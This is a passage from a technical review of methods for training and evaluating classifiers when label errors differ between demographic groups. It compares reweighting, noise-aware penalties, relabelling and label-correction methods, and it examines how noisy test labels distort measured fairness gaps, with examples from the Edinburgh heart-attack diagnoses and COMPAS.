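Jiang and Nachum tested the method on a set of handwritten digits by changing a random 20% of the training labels to "2". Ordinary training had 88.2% accuracy on clean test labels, reweighting had 96.2%, and training on clean labels had 97.9%. Reweighting recovered more than four-fifths of the lost accuracy, but the algorithm was given the correct share of 2s, and the test had no demographic groups. Their tests on standard fairness datasets treat the recorded labels as correct, so those tests can't show how much of the harm from label noise the method removes.

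Reweighting also corrects only imperfectly for randomly missed diagnoses. If a group's labels miss 30% of positives, a true probability of 50% is recorded as 35%. Multiplying the odds of a positive label by 1.86 restores the 50%, but the same factor turns a recorded 60% into 74%, when the true figure is 86%. The right weights can therefore put the cut-off in the right place without giving correct risk scores. *How to be fair?* (2024) found that reweighing, a related method, dealt with selection bias, which affects who is in the data, but not with label bias.

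### Why the results differ

The harmful examples and the recovery theorem differ in the direction of the label errors. Wang and colleagues label some true negatives as positive, which lowers a perfect model's recorded TPR in the noisy group. Blum and Stangl allow only true positives to be mislabeled, which leaves that TPR unchanged. Suppose groups A and B are equal in size and have the same features as in the example where group A suffers, but 70% of group B's true positives are labeled negative and all its true negatives are labeled correctly. Ordinary training with a separate rule for each group would predict "negative" for everyone in group B, whereas equal opportunity would recover the perfect rule for both groups.

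The choice of constraint matters too. Equalised odds rules out the perfect model even if the only label errors are positives labelled negative, because correctly predicting positive for one of these people counts as a false positive. If a quarter of group B is truly positive and half of those people have negative labels, a perfect model has a recorded FPR of 14% in group B and zero in group A, where all positives are labelled correctly. Blum and Stangl also reject demographic parity, but their worked counterexample removes people from the data. Label errors alone can't change a classifier's share of positive predictions, so the best classifier in Blum and Stangl's model still satisfies demographic parity.

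Recovery also requires the best classifier to have equal true positive rates in the two groups. If cases in one group are harder to recognise, equal opportunity would exclude the best classifier even with clean labels.

The Edinburgh diagnoses meet several of these conditions. There were no false positives, and heart attacks were about equally common in women (25%) and men (23%). But the errors weren't random, because the recorded heart attacks were the ones with the highest troponin levels. A model that found all of these and no others would have a recorded TPR of 100% in both sexes, but a true TPR of 50% in women and 89% in men. Enforcing equal opportunity on the recorded labels would not reduce this 39-point gap.

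### A penalty on unequal fit

The Fairness Regularizer, the accuracy-gap penalty that Wei and colleagues proposed for small sub-populations, is a softer version of a constraint. Let a group's fit be the average probability that the model gives to the recorded labels of its members. The training loss is then

average loss + λ × Σ |fit in group i − fit in the whole dataset|,

where the sum is over all groups and λ determines the strength of the penalty. Wei and colleagues keep λ fixed and the same for every group. They argue that a strict constraint could be satisfied by making every group as bad as the worst one.

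The method doesn't require group labels. Wei and colleagues formed groups in two ways, both using a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The first clusters images with similar features, with as many clusters as there are classes. The second uses the network's predictions to divide the images into two groups, one about five times as large as the other. These groups needn't match any demographic category.

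Because the penalty is computed on recorded labels, it suits noise that has the same rate in every group. In that case, a perfect model fits every group's labels equally well and has a penalty of zero. If group A has correct labels and group B has 30% noise, a perfect model that is certain of its predictions has a fit of 100% in group A and 70% in group B. It could lower the penalty only by fitting wrong labels in group B or by becoming less sure of correct ones in group A.

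Wei and colleagues tested the penalty with the same noise rate in every class, which is the favourable case. The table gives average accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, where the largest class is 100 times the size of the smallest. Focal loss gives more weight to hard examples, and logit adjustment shifts predictions towards rare classes.

| Training method | No penalty | Penalty with clusters | Penalty with two groups |
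|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.44% | 45.63% | 46.33% |
| Label smoothing | 30.98% | 43.48% | 44.77% |
| Negative label smoothing | 36.55% | 36.50% | 37.29% |
| Focal loss | 38.20% | 36.34% | 41.74% |
| Peer loss | 33.06% | 32.71% | 33.52% |
| Logit adjustment | 27.32% | 22.41% | 21.93% |

The penalty added about 10 points to ordinary training and 14 to label smoothing, but it hardly changed peer loss and made logit adjustment worse. On CIFAR-100, the version with clusters often made little difference. Wei and colleagues attribute this to very noisy estimates of each group's fit, since a batch of 128 images contains only about one image per cluster.

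On Clothing1M, whose label errors occurred naturally, the gains were much smaller. With λ = 1, the best accuracy of ordinary training rose from 72.68% to 72.99%, and the other five methods gained between 0.03 and 0.24 points. Differences this small could easily be chance variation between training runs.

All these figures are average accuracies, so they don't measure whether the penalty narrowed any gap. Wei and colleagues plot per-class accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 50% noise and a size ratio of 50, and report that the weakest classes consistently improved. That suggests the gaps between classes narrowed, but they give no figures for the gaps. They also did not test the penalty on demographic groups or with noise rates that differ between groups.

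## Corrections that use group information or clean labels

A constraint on recorded labels can't correct errors that differ between groups if the developer doesn't know how they differ. Several methods therefore require extra information, such as a transition matrix for each group or a small set of examples with clean labels. POTER, for example, compares training images with clean images of minority groups. The other methods differ in what they require and in how directly their evaluations measured the remaining performance gap between groups.

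### Two penalties on the sufficiency gap

Zhang and colleagues designed two penalties, CMI-REG and SUF-REG, which a developer can add to any of the seven losses in their experiments. CMI-REG penalises the conditional mutual information between true class and group, given the score. This quantity measures how much better one could predict people's true classes from score and group together than from the score alone. It is zero if the same score means the same true probability in every group. With K classes, the sufficiency gap is at most

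(√2/K) × √(conditional mutual information),

so driving the information to zero also closes the gap. Take the earlier example in which a score of 60% means a true probability of 60% in group A and 85.7% in group B. With equal numbers from each group, the information is 0.043. The bound is then 14.7 percentage points, not far above the actual gap of 12.9.

The developer doesn't know the true classes, so the method estimates the information with two small auxiliary models, or "heads", each a single linear layer. One predicts the true class from the main model's score, and the other from the score and the group. Each training step has three parts:

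1. The heads learn from a batch of recorded labels, using forward correction with the matrix for each person's group.
2. Backward correction with the same matrices estimates each head's loss on the true labels. The penalty is the first head's loss minus the second's.
3. The main model updates to reduce its usual loss plus λ times the penalty.

To lower the penalty, the main model has to give group B's members higher scores than group A's members, so rescaling everyone's score in the same way wouldn't help. The model doesn't require group labels once it is in use, so it may have to infer the difference from other features.

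SUF-REG penalises the gap directly. Its two heads predict recorded labels, and the method uses inverse noise matrices to convert these predictions into probabilities of the true label. It uses the group's matrix for one head and the pooled matrix for the other, then averages the absolute difference between the converted predictions. The pooled matrix isn't exact at every score, so the penalty can be above zero even when there is no true gap. CMI-REG avoids this by using each person's own group matrix throughout.

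### How much of the gap the penalties close

The main experiments were the ones with wrong labels in one group only, known matrices and clean validation labels. Each cell gives AUROC, then the sufficiency gap:

| Training | Income | Adult | Law school | Crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.731, 0.040 | 0.899, 0.029 | 0.581, 0.108 | 0.741, 0.075 |
| Ordinary + CMI-REG | 0.736, 0.033 | 0.903, 0.016 | 0.708, 0.072 | 0.748, 0.065 |
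| Ordinary + SUF-REG | 0.732, 0.035 | 0.894, 0.029 | 0.712, 0.089 | 0.804, 0.057 |
| Forward correction | 0.801, 0.038 | 0.887, 0.024 | 0.436, 0.097 | 0.788, 0.056 |
| Forward + CMI-REG | 0.802, 0.019 | 0.887, 0.023 | 0.664, 0.075 | 0.797, 0.052 |
| Forward + SUF-REG | 0.812, 0.059 | 0.898, 0.032 | 0.690, 0.091 | 0.789, 0.053 |
| Ordinary, on clean labels | 0.854, 0.003 | 0.919, 0.013 | 0.838, 0.018 | 0.825, 0.046 |

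On the income data, CMI-REG halved forward correction's gap, from 0.038 to 0.019, without lowering AUROC. The gap with clean labels was 0.003, so the noise-induced gap was 0.016, or 43% of the 0.037 under ordinary training. No other method in this test reduced it as much. On Adult, adding CMI-REG to ordinary training removed about four-fifths of the noise-induced gap.

The benefit depends on the loss. Across all seven losses and four datasets, CMI-REG narrowed the gap in 21 of 28 cases and widened it in six. The worst failure was peer loss on the income data, where the gap rose from 0.030 to 0.054 and AUROC fell from 0.730 to 0.686. SUF-REG narrowed the gap in 16 cases and widened it in ten. Zhang and colleagues suggest that SUF-REG is harder to optimise.

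The smallest gap on the law school data was 0.050, from generalised cross-entropy with CMI-REG, but that model's AUROC was only 0.257.

It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the penalty and how much from the matrices. If forward correction used a pooled matrix, as its results suggest, then CMI-REG used information that forward correction did not. A comparison with forward correction using each group's own matrix and no penalty would help separate the two effects, but it is missing. Knowing the group rates doesn't guarantee success. Group-weighted peer loss also uses them, and its gap on Adult was 0.035, wider than under ordinary training. However, that loss was designed for equalised odds, which is a different target.

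### When the matrices are estimates

Developers rarely know the matrices. Zhang and colleagues repeated some tests with matrices estimated by confident learning, still choosing settings with clean validation labels. The next table shows ordinary training on Adult, with and without CMI-REG, after they flipped women's labels in both directions:

| Women's labels flipped | No penalty | CMI-REG, known matrices | CMI-REG, estimated matrices |
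|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.760, 0.093 | 0.878, 0.022 | 0.782, 0.061 |
| 80% | 0.476, 0.090 | 0.831, 0.047 | 0.622, 0.101 |

Estimated matrices preserved less than half of the improvement in the gap at 60% and none of it at 80%.

The hardest test combined estimated matrices with noisy validation labels. Zhang and colleagues write that their penalties consistently achieved lower gaps in this test, but their results for errors in one direction are mixed. CMI-REG narrowed the gap for nearly every loss on Adult and the law school data, but widened it for five of seven losses on the income data and six of seven on the crime data. With forward correction on the income data, CMI-REG had a gap of 0.103, compared with 0.065 for ordinary training without a penalty.

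In the datasets with naturally occurring errors, the noise had added little to the gap between subgroups. But on the exam results, CMI-REG reduced the gaps of the noise-aware losses to between 0.048 and 0.057, close to the 0.050 of ordinary training, so it mostly undid harm that those losses had caused.

A developer with clean labels for some people in each group could count the label errors instead of estimating them from noisy data. Zhang and colleagues' bound on the resulting inaccuracy suggests how many clean labels are needed. With two classes, 30% of labels flipped and 95% confidence, the bound applies only once a group has about 220 people with both a recorded and a true label. That is a worst-case figure, but it would mean checking a lot of labels for a small group.

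### Tracing a group's errors to individual labels

Instead of correcting for noise in bulk, Adebayo and colleagues look for the particular labels that harm a group. Their tool is the influence function, which estimates how a model would change if one training example changed, without retraining it. For a group measure M, such as a group's calibration error on a held-out set, the influence of example j's label is approximately

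−∇M · H⁻¹ · ∂(∇ℓⱼ)/∂yⱼ,

where ℓⱼ is the loss on the example, yⱼ is its label, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The last factor describes how changing the label changes the pull that the example exerts on the parameters. H⁻¹ converts this pull into a movement of the parameters, and ∇M converts the movement into a change in the group's measure.

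These experiments use only logistic regression, for which the last factor in the formula is the example's features with the sign reversed. This factor doesn't depend on the recorded label, so two people with identical features have the same influence even if their labels differ. Deciding which of them to relabel therefore also requires considering the direction of the change, because changing a negative label to a positive one has the opposite effect to changing a positive label to a negative one.

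To test detection, Adebayo and colleagues flipped between 10% and 30% of training labels at random, ranked the examples, and counted how many of the top 50 had flipped labels:

| Ranking | Census | Credit default | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence of the label on the group measure | 71% | 69% | 82% |
| Influence of the whole example on the group measure | 47% | 51% | 45% |
| Training loss | 11% | 21% | 15% |

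Picking examples at random would find 10% to 30%. Ranking by label influence did far better. Confident learning and MEIDTM, a noise-aware method from the earlier test, found only 15% to 25% on the census and credit tasks.

The failure of the training loss is suspicious. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that modern models memorise wrong labels and so have a low loss on them. But a logistic regression with 10 features can't memorise 100,000 labels, and the examples it gets most confidently wrong should include many flipped ones. If something went wrong with this baseline, the comparison overstates the influence method's advantage.

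They then tried automatic relabelling. With 20% of labels wrong, they flipped the 20% of labels with the most influence on calibration and trained for one more pass. They report that calibration improved in every group, and most in the smallest, but give no figures, so the size of the remaining gap is unknown. The detection test is also weak evidence about relabelling, because on one of the income tasks it covered 50 labels, whereas relabelling would change about 22,000. Relabelling would reduce the number of errors only if more than half of those 22,000 labels were wrong.

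The method also requires correct labels in the held-out set. Adebayo and colleagues report ranking training labels by their effect on test calibration and then measuring test calibration again. If both steps used the same people, some of the improvement may not carry over to new people.

A theorem in the paper states that relabelling can't increase a group's calibration error. The proof relies on an earlier result that

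calibration error ≤ 2√((loss − lowest possible loss)/κ),

where κ describes how sharply the loss curves. It argues that relabelling lowers the loss, which lowers the right-hand side, and concludes that the calibration error falls as well. This doesn't follow, because a lower ceiling doesn't force down the quantity beneath it. If the ceiling fell from 20% to 15%, the calibration error could still rise from 5% to 8%. The claim that relabelling lowers the loss is also borrowed, from a method that picks labels by their influence on loss. Adebayo and colleagues pick labels by their influence on calibration, and a change can improve calibration while making predictions less accurate. The case for relabelling therefore rests on the experiment.

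### A small set of checked labels

Hospitals often label patients with an automatic rule and have a clinician check a sample of records. Tjandra and Wiens (2023), in *Leveraging an Alignment Set in Tackling Instance-Dependent Label Noise*, use such a sample to learn which labels are likely to be wrong. Each example in this "alignment set" has both a recorded and a true label, and in some examples the two differ. The method trains a main network to predict the true class and an auxiliary network to predict the probability β that a recorded label is correct, given that label and the person's features.

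Training has two stages. In the first, both networks learn from the alignment set alone. In the second, they use all the data and take turns:

- The main network learns from the recorded labels, with each example weighted by β, while continuing to train on the true labels in the alignment set.
- The auxiliary network then updates so that β is high where the main network agrees with the recorded label. It also continues to train on the alignment set, because otherwise it could minimise its loss by setting every β to zero.

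Weighting by β gives less influence to a group with many wrong labels. To compensate, the method divides each group's weights by the group's average β, which estimates its share of correct labels.

Tjandra and Wiens prove that the weighted loss equals the clean loss on average, assuming that every example in a group has the same chance of having a correct label. But the method is meant for noise that depends on the individual. In the Edinburgh data, a perfect β would make training ignore the 56 women with missed heart attacks. Of the 392 women left, 55 (14%) have a heart attack, compared with 25% of all the women. Dividing by 1 − r gives women more weight overall but leaves this share at 14%. For men, the share falls only from 23% to 21%. The main network would therefore still underestimate women's risk more than men's, unless the alignment set corrected it.

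Tjandra and Wiens tested their method on simulated data, intensive care records, census incomes and records of US defendants. They flipped labels according to a random combination of features, so that similar people tended to have the same errors. They measured fairness by averaging the gaps in true and false positive rates at every possible cut-off and subtracting the result from one. Their overall score was the harmonic mean of this measure and AUROC. For predicting respiratory failure, their method scored 0.84 and the next best scored 0.81.

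The combined score doesn't show where the advantage comes from. In one experiment on simulated data, their method's clearest benefit was in ranking people correctly (measured by AUROC) rather than in closing the gap between groups. They held the majority's noise rate at 20% and raised the minority's from 20% to 90%. The method had the best AUROC until the minority's rate reached 80%. On the fairness measure alone, it was no better than the other methods until the minority's rate passed 40%. Above that, it did better than most, but only about as well as Transition, an existing method that learns a correction for instance-dependent noise.

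The comparison was demanding because every competing method also received the true labels in the alignment set, which may be why some of them had small gaps. The experiments therefore don't measure how much clean labels help compared with having none.

Checking about 3% of the training data was enough for good results on most tasks. The method still worked with an unrepresentative alignment set, as long as the minority made up between 20% and 80% of it. Transition matched its results on the real datasets once the alignment set exceeded 5%.

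The census experiment had 1,000 training examples and an alignment set of 100, half of which was used for validation. About 16 of the remaining 50 people were women, and on average fewer than two of those women had a high income. The auxiliary network could learn very little from them about how high-earning women's labels go wrong, so it must have relied on patterns it applied to both sexes.

### Searching for errors group by group

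Decoupled confident learning, or DeCoLe, requires group labels but no clean ones. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2025), in *Bias-Aware Mislabeling Detection via Decoupled Confident Learning*, describe the procedure, which treats each group separately:

1. Train a model on the group's recorded labels and predict each member's probability of a positive label, using a model that hasn't trained on that person.
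2. Average these probabilities among members with positive labels and among those with negative labels.
3. Flag a negative label if the person's probability is at least the average for positive labels. Flag a positive label if the probability is no higher than the average for negative labels.

Ordinary confident learning does the same with one model and one pair of averages for all groups. Suppose that groups A and B have equal numbers of true positives, who are easy to recognise, and that a random half of B's are wrongly labelled negative. A model that can tell the groups apart gives true positives a probability of 100% in A and 50% in B. The average probability among everyone labelled positive is 83%, so ordinary confident learning flags none of B's mislabelled positives. DeCoLe uses B's own average of 50% and flags all of them.

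DeCoLe would do much worse on the Edinburgh data. The women whose heart attacks were missed had lower troponin levels, so a good model of the recorded labels would give them a probability well below the average for women with a recorded heart attack. Separate thresholds for each group help when one group has more label errors, but not when the errors follow a pattern that the model can learn.

With separate models, small groups also lose the help that a group with better labels can provide, as it probably did in the experiment with coloured digits.

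*Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (2023) and the later study both tested DeCoLe on a hate speech dataset that gives each post an ordinary label and a more careful one based on eight aspects, such as whether the post humiliates people or incites violence. Li and colleagues report that DeCoLe found more of the wrong labels than existing detection methods and improved detection for every targeted group. The errors occurred naturally, which makes the test more realistic than most. However, DeCoLe produces a list of suspect labels for people to review, and finding more errors does not necessarily narrow a classifier's performance gap between groups. If reviewers corrected most of the errors in one group and few in another, the noise rates could become more unequal.

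Graph-based Fairness-aware Label Correction (GFLC), the method by Sulaiman and Roy, changes labels without human review. Like Fair-OBNC, it aims for similar rates of positive labels in each group. That goal would have suited Edinburgh fairly well, because the true rates of heart attacks were almost equal for women and men, while the recorded rates were 12% and 20%. Raising the women's rate to 20% would add 35 diagnoses. If they all went to women whose heart attacks the test had missed, the miss rate for women would fall from 50% to 19%, compared with 11% for men. A graph that connects similar patients can find those women only if missed cases resemble recorded ones.

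### Adding noise to the cleaner group

If unequal noise rates cause the gap, a developer could also equalise them by adding errors to the labels of the less noisy groups. This is easier than correcting the noisier labels, which requires knowing which ones are wrong. Sulaiman and Roy cite a 2021 paper on when adding errors is beneficial.

For labels that flip in both directions, suppose that one group has a noise rate of e₁ and another has a higher rate, e₂, both below 50%. Flipping each label in the first group with probability

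(e₂ − e₁)/(1 − 2e₁)

brings its rate up to e₂. With rates of 5% and 25%, the probability is 22%. Both groups then have the same transition matrix, so the earlier result about sufficiency under equal noise applies, and a symmetric loss no longer gives the noisier group less weight.

This correction loses information. By the earlier measure, in which a noisy label carries as much information as (1 − 2e)² clean ones, each label in the first group drops from 0.81 to 0.25 of a clean label, which is equivalent to discarding more than two-thirds of that group's data. The noisier group's labels are no better than before, so part of the gap may close only because the first group does worse.

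When the only label errors are missed positives, the developer changes some of the cleaner group's positive labels to negative. In Edinburgh, this would mean relabeling 52 of the 117 recorded heart attacks in men, so that half of the cases in each sex would go unrecorded. If all the errors were random, a score of 20% would then correspond to a true risk of about 40% for everyone. The developer needs to know only the ratio of the two groups' detection rates, which is 1.8 to 1 here.

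But a model that needlessly halves its estimates of men's risk would miss more of their heart attacks unless the developer also lowered the treatment cut-off. Loss correction with a separate noise matrix for each group would keep all the diagnoses, so balancing makes sense mainly when the developer can estimate how the groups' noise rates compare but not the rates themselves.

### Requirements and remaining gaps

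The table compares the methods. For the two penalties, the last column gives the share of the noise-induced gap that remained with the best choice of loss on each of the four datasets. These figures exclude models that ranked people worse than chance.

| Method | Group labels | Clean labels | Assumption about the noise | Measure it targets | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMI-REG | In training | For validation in the main tests | Random within each class and group, with known matrices | Sufficiency gap | 19% to 60% |
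| SUF-REG | In training | For validation in the main tests | Same as CMI-REG | Sufficiency gap | 24% to 79% |
| Influence-based relabelling | In the held-out set | In the held-out set | None stated, but tested only with uniform noise | Calibration error in each group | Smaller, but no figures given |
| Alignment set | In training | About 3% of training data or more | Features and recorded label predict which labels are wrong | AUROC, and gaps in true and false positive rates | Similar to other methods until 40% of minority labels are wrong |
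| DeCoLe | In error detection | None | Random within each class and group | Share of wrong labels found | Not the target of the method |
| GFLC | In label correction | None | Groups have similar true rates of positives | Difference in rates of positive labels | Depends on whether the true rates are equal |
| Noise balancing | In training | None, if the relative noise rates are known | Random within each class and group | Differences in noise rates | No sufficiency gap in theory, but less accurate for the cleaner group |

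## Measuring group gaps when test labels are wrong

Most of the experiments so far measured gaps on clean test labels, which researchers had because they added the noise themselves. A developer with one noisy dataset usually has to test a model on labels as unreliable as the training labels.

Suppose a model's true error rate in a group is e, a share n of the group's test labels is wrong, and the two kinds of error are independent. With two classes, a prediction disagrees with the recorded label if either the prediction or the label is wrong, but not if both are. So

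measured error = e(1 − n) + n(1 − e).

| Group | True error | Wrong test labels | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 5% | 14% |
| B | 10% | 20% | 26% |
| C | 20% | 10% | 26% |

The model is equally accurate for groups A and B, but the test shows a 12-point gap between them. The test shows no gap between B and C, although the model makes twice as many mistakes in C.

If both groups have the same noise rate n, the measured gap is (1 − 2n) times the true gap. With 20% noise, a 10-point gap is measured as 6 points. The factor is the same for every model, so with enough test data, a developer can still tell which of two methods leaves the smaller gap.

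When test labels are noisier for one group than another, the measured gap can widen even though the true gap narrows. Suppose group A's test labels are all correct and 40% of group B's are wrong. A noise-aware method lowers the true error from 20% to 15% in A and from 30% to 24% in B, so the true gap narrows from 10 points to 9. The measured gap widens from 26 points to almost 30, because only a fifth of B's improvement appears in its measured error.

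A developer who knows n can recover the true error as (measured error − n)/(1 − 2n). For group B in the table, this gives the correct 10%. But a developer who thought that 15% of the labels were wrong, when 20% were, would get 15.7%.

### When noise-aware training looks worse

The independence assumption fails if a model has learned the errors in the test labels. A model that exactly reproduced the Edinburgh hospital's standard diagnoses would have a measured error of zero for both sexes, but its true error would equal the noise rate, 12.5% for women and 2.4% for men. A perfect model would have a true error of zero and measured errors of 12.5% and 2.4%, so it would look less accurate and less fair than the first model when tested on the recorded labels.

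Nagaraj and colleagues ran experiments in which something similar happened to overall accuracy. They used five clinical datasets and treated the original labels as correct. Two datasets concern deaths from cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood. The others concern deaths within five years of a lung cancer diagnosis, deaths in intensive care, and the survival of seriously ill patients. They flipped 5%, 20% or 40% of the positive labels and trained models in the ordinary way and with the loss correction by Natarajan and colleagues. These are the error rates of logistic regression on the training data with 40% of positives flipped:

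| Dataset | Measured error, ordinary → corrected | True error, ordinary → corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Shock, eICU records | 28.2% → 33.5% | 41.0% → 24.3% |
| Shock, MIMIC records | 27.4% → 32.5% | 34.9% → 20.1% |
| Lung cancer | 30.0% → 36.5% | 43.0% → 31.1% |
| Intensive care | 27.7% → 30.9% | 33.2% → 19.4% |
| Serious illness | 29.7% → 38.6% | 44.2% → 33.9% |

In every dataset, loss correction lowered the true error by at least 10 points but raised the measured error. A developer without clean labels would probably have rejected it. If only one group's labels had been noisy, a method that improved that group's predictions could, for the same reason, have appeared to make them worse.

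Noisy test labels also distort measurements of calibration. With 10% uniform noise, ordinary training turns a true probability of 90% into a score of 82%, which looks correct when checked against equally noisy test labels. A noise-aware method that correctly gave 90% would look overconfident by 8 points.

Adebayo and colleagues measured how sensitive calibration is to wrong test labels. They kept each model fixed, flipped up to 30% of the test labels at random, and recalculated the calibration error in the largest and smallest demographic groups. On an income task, flipping 10% of the labels changed the calibration error by at least 20%. The percentage change was greater for the smallest group in all six tasks.

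A few flipped test labels can dramatically change the measured performance of a small group, so a single test of a small group is unreliable. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, a group of 100 will typically have between 4 and 16 wrong labels, while a group of 10,000 will have close to 1,000. But if label errors consistently have a larger effect on one group, its size may not be the only cause, as with flipped training labels. The model may also have been better calibrated for one group to begin with.

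### How much noise would overturn a finding

If the noise rates are unknown, a developer can still work out how much noise would change a conclusion. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) does this for tools that predict whether offenders will reoffend. The available data record arrests, so they miss people who reoffend without being arrested. The evidence that arrest rates depend on race is strongest for drug crimes and weak for violent ones.

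Their main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool whose scores US courts have used. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate for Black defendants than for White ones. Defenders replied that the tool was calibrated, meaning a given score corresponded to the same rearrest rate in both groups. A tool can't generally have both calibrated scores and equal error rates when the groups' reoffending rates differ, so some people saw the unequal error rates as a by-product of different arrest rates.

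Fogliato and colleagues assume that the arrest data are correct for Black defendants but miss some White reoffenders. (They make this assumption for simplicity, and one can read it as the extra share of White reoffenders whom the police miss.) They put no restriction on who these hidden reoffenders are. For White defendants, COMPAS had a false positive rate of 23% and a false negative rate of 48%, measured by arrests. Counting the hidden reoffenders changes both figures:

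- The false negative rate falls, and so moves closer to the lower rate for Black defendants, only if COMPAS rated less than 48% of the hidden reoffenders low-risk.
- The false positive rate rises towards the higher rate for Black defendants only if COMPAS rated less than 23% of them high-risk.

They can't both be true, because every hidden reoffender is rated either low-risk or high-risk, so hidden reoffending can't make both gaps smaller than the arrest data suggest. If hidden reoffenders made up 12% of White defendants, the two groups would have the same reoffending rate. Even then, most ways of dividing the hidden reoffenders between high and low scores make the gaps larger than the arrest data suggest. This counts against the idea that the gaps merely reflect different reoffending rates.

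A small amount of hidden reoffending could overturn the finding that COMPAS was calibrated. COMPAS would fail one standard statistical test if 7% of White defendants were hidden reoffenders, regardless of which defendants they were, and could fail it at 4%. It would fail another test with 20 hidden reoffenders if all of them had a score of 8 out of 10. A tool that Fogliato and colleagues built from Pennsylvania sentencing data appeared to overestimate the risk of White offenders, but that finding could disappear if 3% of White offenders were hidden reoffenders.

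These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that the police miss 20 people who all have the same score. Without an assumption about who the hidden reoffenders are, the range of possible values soon becomes too wide to be useful. For example, the AUROC of COMPAS for White defendants is 0.69 when measured by arrests, but if 12% of them are hidden reoffenders, the true AUROC could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.84.

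### Why noisy labels don't reveal the noise rates

Recorded labels alone don't determine a group's noise rate. Suppose the recorded share of positives in a group ranges from 10% among the healthiest-looking patients to 60% among the sickest-looking. The labels might all be correct, or they might miss 40% of cases, in which case the true shares range from 17% to 100%. Every miss rate in between fits equally well, however much data there is. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the matrices generally can't be estimated without further information or assumptions.

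One possible assumption is that the data contain anchor points, which are examples whose true class is certain (the "perfect examples" of Patrini and colleagues). If the sickest-looking patients are all ill but only 60% of them have a positive label, the labels miss 40% of cases. This estimate can be wrong if only one group has such patients. Suppose the labels miss 25% of cases in both groups. In group A, the sickest-looking patients are all ill, and 75% have a positive label. In group B, symptoms are less typical, so only 80% of the sickest-looking patients are ill and 60% have a positive label. A developer who treated both sets of patients as anchor points would estimate a miss rate of 25% for A and 40% for B. Loss correction with these rates would overstate risk in group B by a quarter, creating a difference between the groups that the noise hadn't caused.

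Several independent labels for each example can replace anchor points. *InstanT* (2023) restates a proof by Yang Liu, Hao Cheng and Kun Zhang that three labels are enough to identify the transition matrix and two are not. The reason is easiest to see by counting unknowns. For a given kind of patient there are three: the true share of positives, the miss rate and the false positive rate. Two labels with the same error rates supply only two independent facts, namely how often one label is positive and how often both are. The two explanations below fit these facts equally well, and only a third label separates them:

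| | 50% are ill, and 20% of labels are wrong in each class | 73.5% are ill, and labels miss 32% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| One label is positive | 50% | 50% |
| Two labels are both positive | 34% | 34% |
| Three labels are all positive | 26% | 23% |

The three labels can describe different things. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) covers images with several labels each, such as one for every object in the picture. The noise in one label can be identified using two others, provided those two are informative about its true value and independent of each other once that value is known.

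The method's weak point is its assumption that labelers make errors independently. If three Edinburgh cardiologists had all relied on the standard troponin test, they would have wrongly agreed that the same 56 women had not had heart attacks, and the method would have estimated that those labels contained no errors.

Developers can avoid these assumptions by getting clean labels for a random sample of each group, and they can also use those labels in training. The resulting estimate of the gap is direct but not very precise. With 400 checked people per group and an error rate of about 10% in each, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 4 percentage points.

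### What causes the errors

Knowledge of how the labels came about can also show what a test on them means. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, study this with causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. They treat the recorded label as a proxy for the true one and ask what a test for a sufficiency gap on the proxy implies about the true label. The answer depends on which causes which, and on whether group membership affects the second of the two by some other route:

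| Relation between the labels | If the test finds a gap | If the test finds no gap |
|---|---|---|
| The true class causes the recorded label, and group has no separate effect on it | There is a true gap | There is no true gap, under extra assumptions |
| The true class causes the recorded label, and group also affects it | A true gap may or may not exist | There is a true gap, under extra assumptions |
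| The recorded label causes the true outcome, and group has no separate effect on it | There is a true gap, under extra assumptions | There is no true gap |

The extra assumptions mostly rule out cases where two effects happen to cancel or where the labels are too noisy to show a real difference. In the first row, with two classes, these assumptions hold if errors are random within each class and the transition matrix is invertible. This gives Zhang and colleagues' result for groups with equal noise.

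The Edinburgh diagnoses belong in the second row, because sex affected whether the standard test recorded a heart attack. Finding no gap between groups on such labels is a warning sign. Mhasawade and colleagues point out that a common way to close a sufficiency gap, training a separate model for each group, can therefore introduce unfairness if the developer judges success by a biased label.

Their real-world example is a tool that US health insurers used to select patients for extra care. It predicted healthcare spending as a proxy for need. It predicted spending well for all groups, but Black patients had more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score, because unequal access to care reduced spending on Black patients. An earlier workshop version, *A Causal Perspective on Label Bias*, reports experiments on synthetic insurance data in which testing on a biased proxy hid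 unfairness with respect to the true label.

The example also suggests testing the model on a second label, which can be noisy as long as its errors don't depend on group. If the model has a sufficiency gap on that label, there is a true gap. Such a label is hard to find. In Edinburgh, one might use death or another heart attack within a year. But doctors treat the heart attacks they diagnose, and they diagnosed more of the men's, so sex could also affect this outcome through treatment.

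A developer can't use the graphs to measure a gap. Drawing them also requires outside knowledge, because a dataset with only recorded labels doesn't show whether the first or second row applies.

### Choosing a model with noisy labels

Wrong labels also affect which model a developer chooses. Most noise-aware methods have settings to tune, such as q in generalised cross-entropy, and developers usually pick the settings that do best on validation data. Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of choosing settings in their experiments with wrong labels in one group. Two used the Brier score, the average squared difference between a model's score and the label, one with clean validation labels and the other with noisy ones. The third picked the model with the smallest sufficiency gap according to their formula, which requires the transition matrices but no clean labels. The fourth used the default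 settings.

The table shows AUROC and sufficiency gap on clean test labels, averaged over seven losses, with and without the CMI-REG penalty:

| Data and direction of errors | Clean labels | Noisy labels | Gap formula | Default settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one direction | 0.730, 0.040 | 0.681, 0.058 | 0.643, 0.030 | 0.677, 0.058 |
| Income, one direction, CMI-REG | 0.731, 0.035 | 0.678, 0.058 | 0.606, 0.035 | 0.686, 0.054 |
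| Adult, one direction | 0.893, 0.026 | 0.893, 0.026 | 0.876, 0.024 | 0.869, 0.022 |
| Adult, both directions | 0.529, 0.100 | 0.650, 0.107 | 0.640, 0.097 | 0.619, 0.109 |
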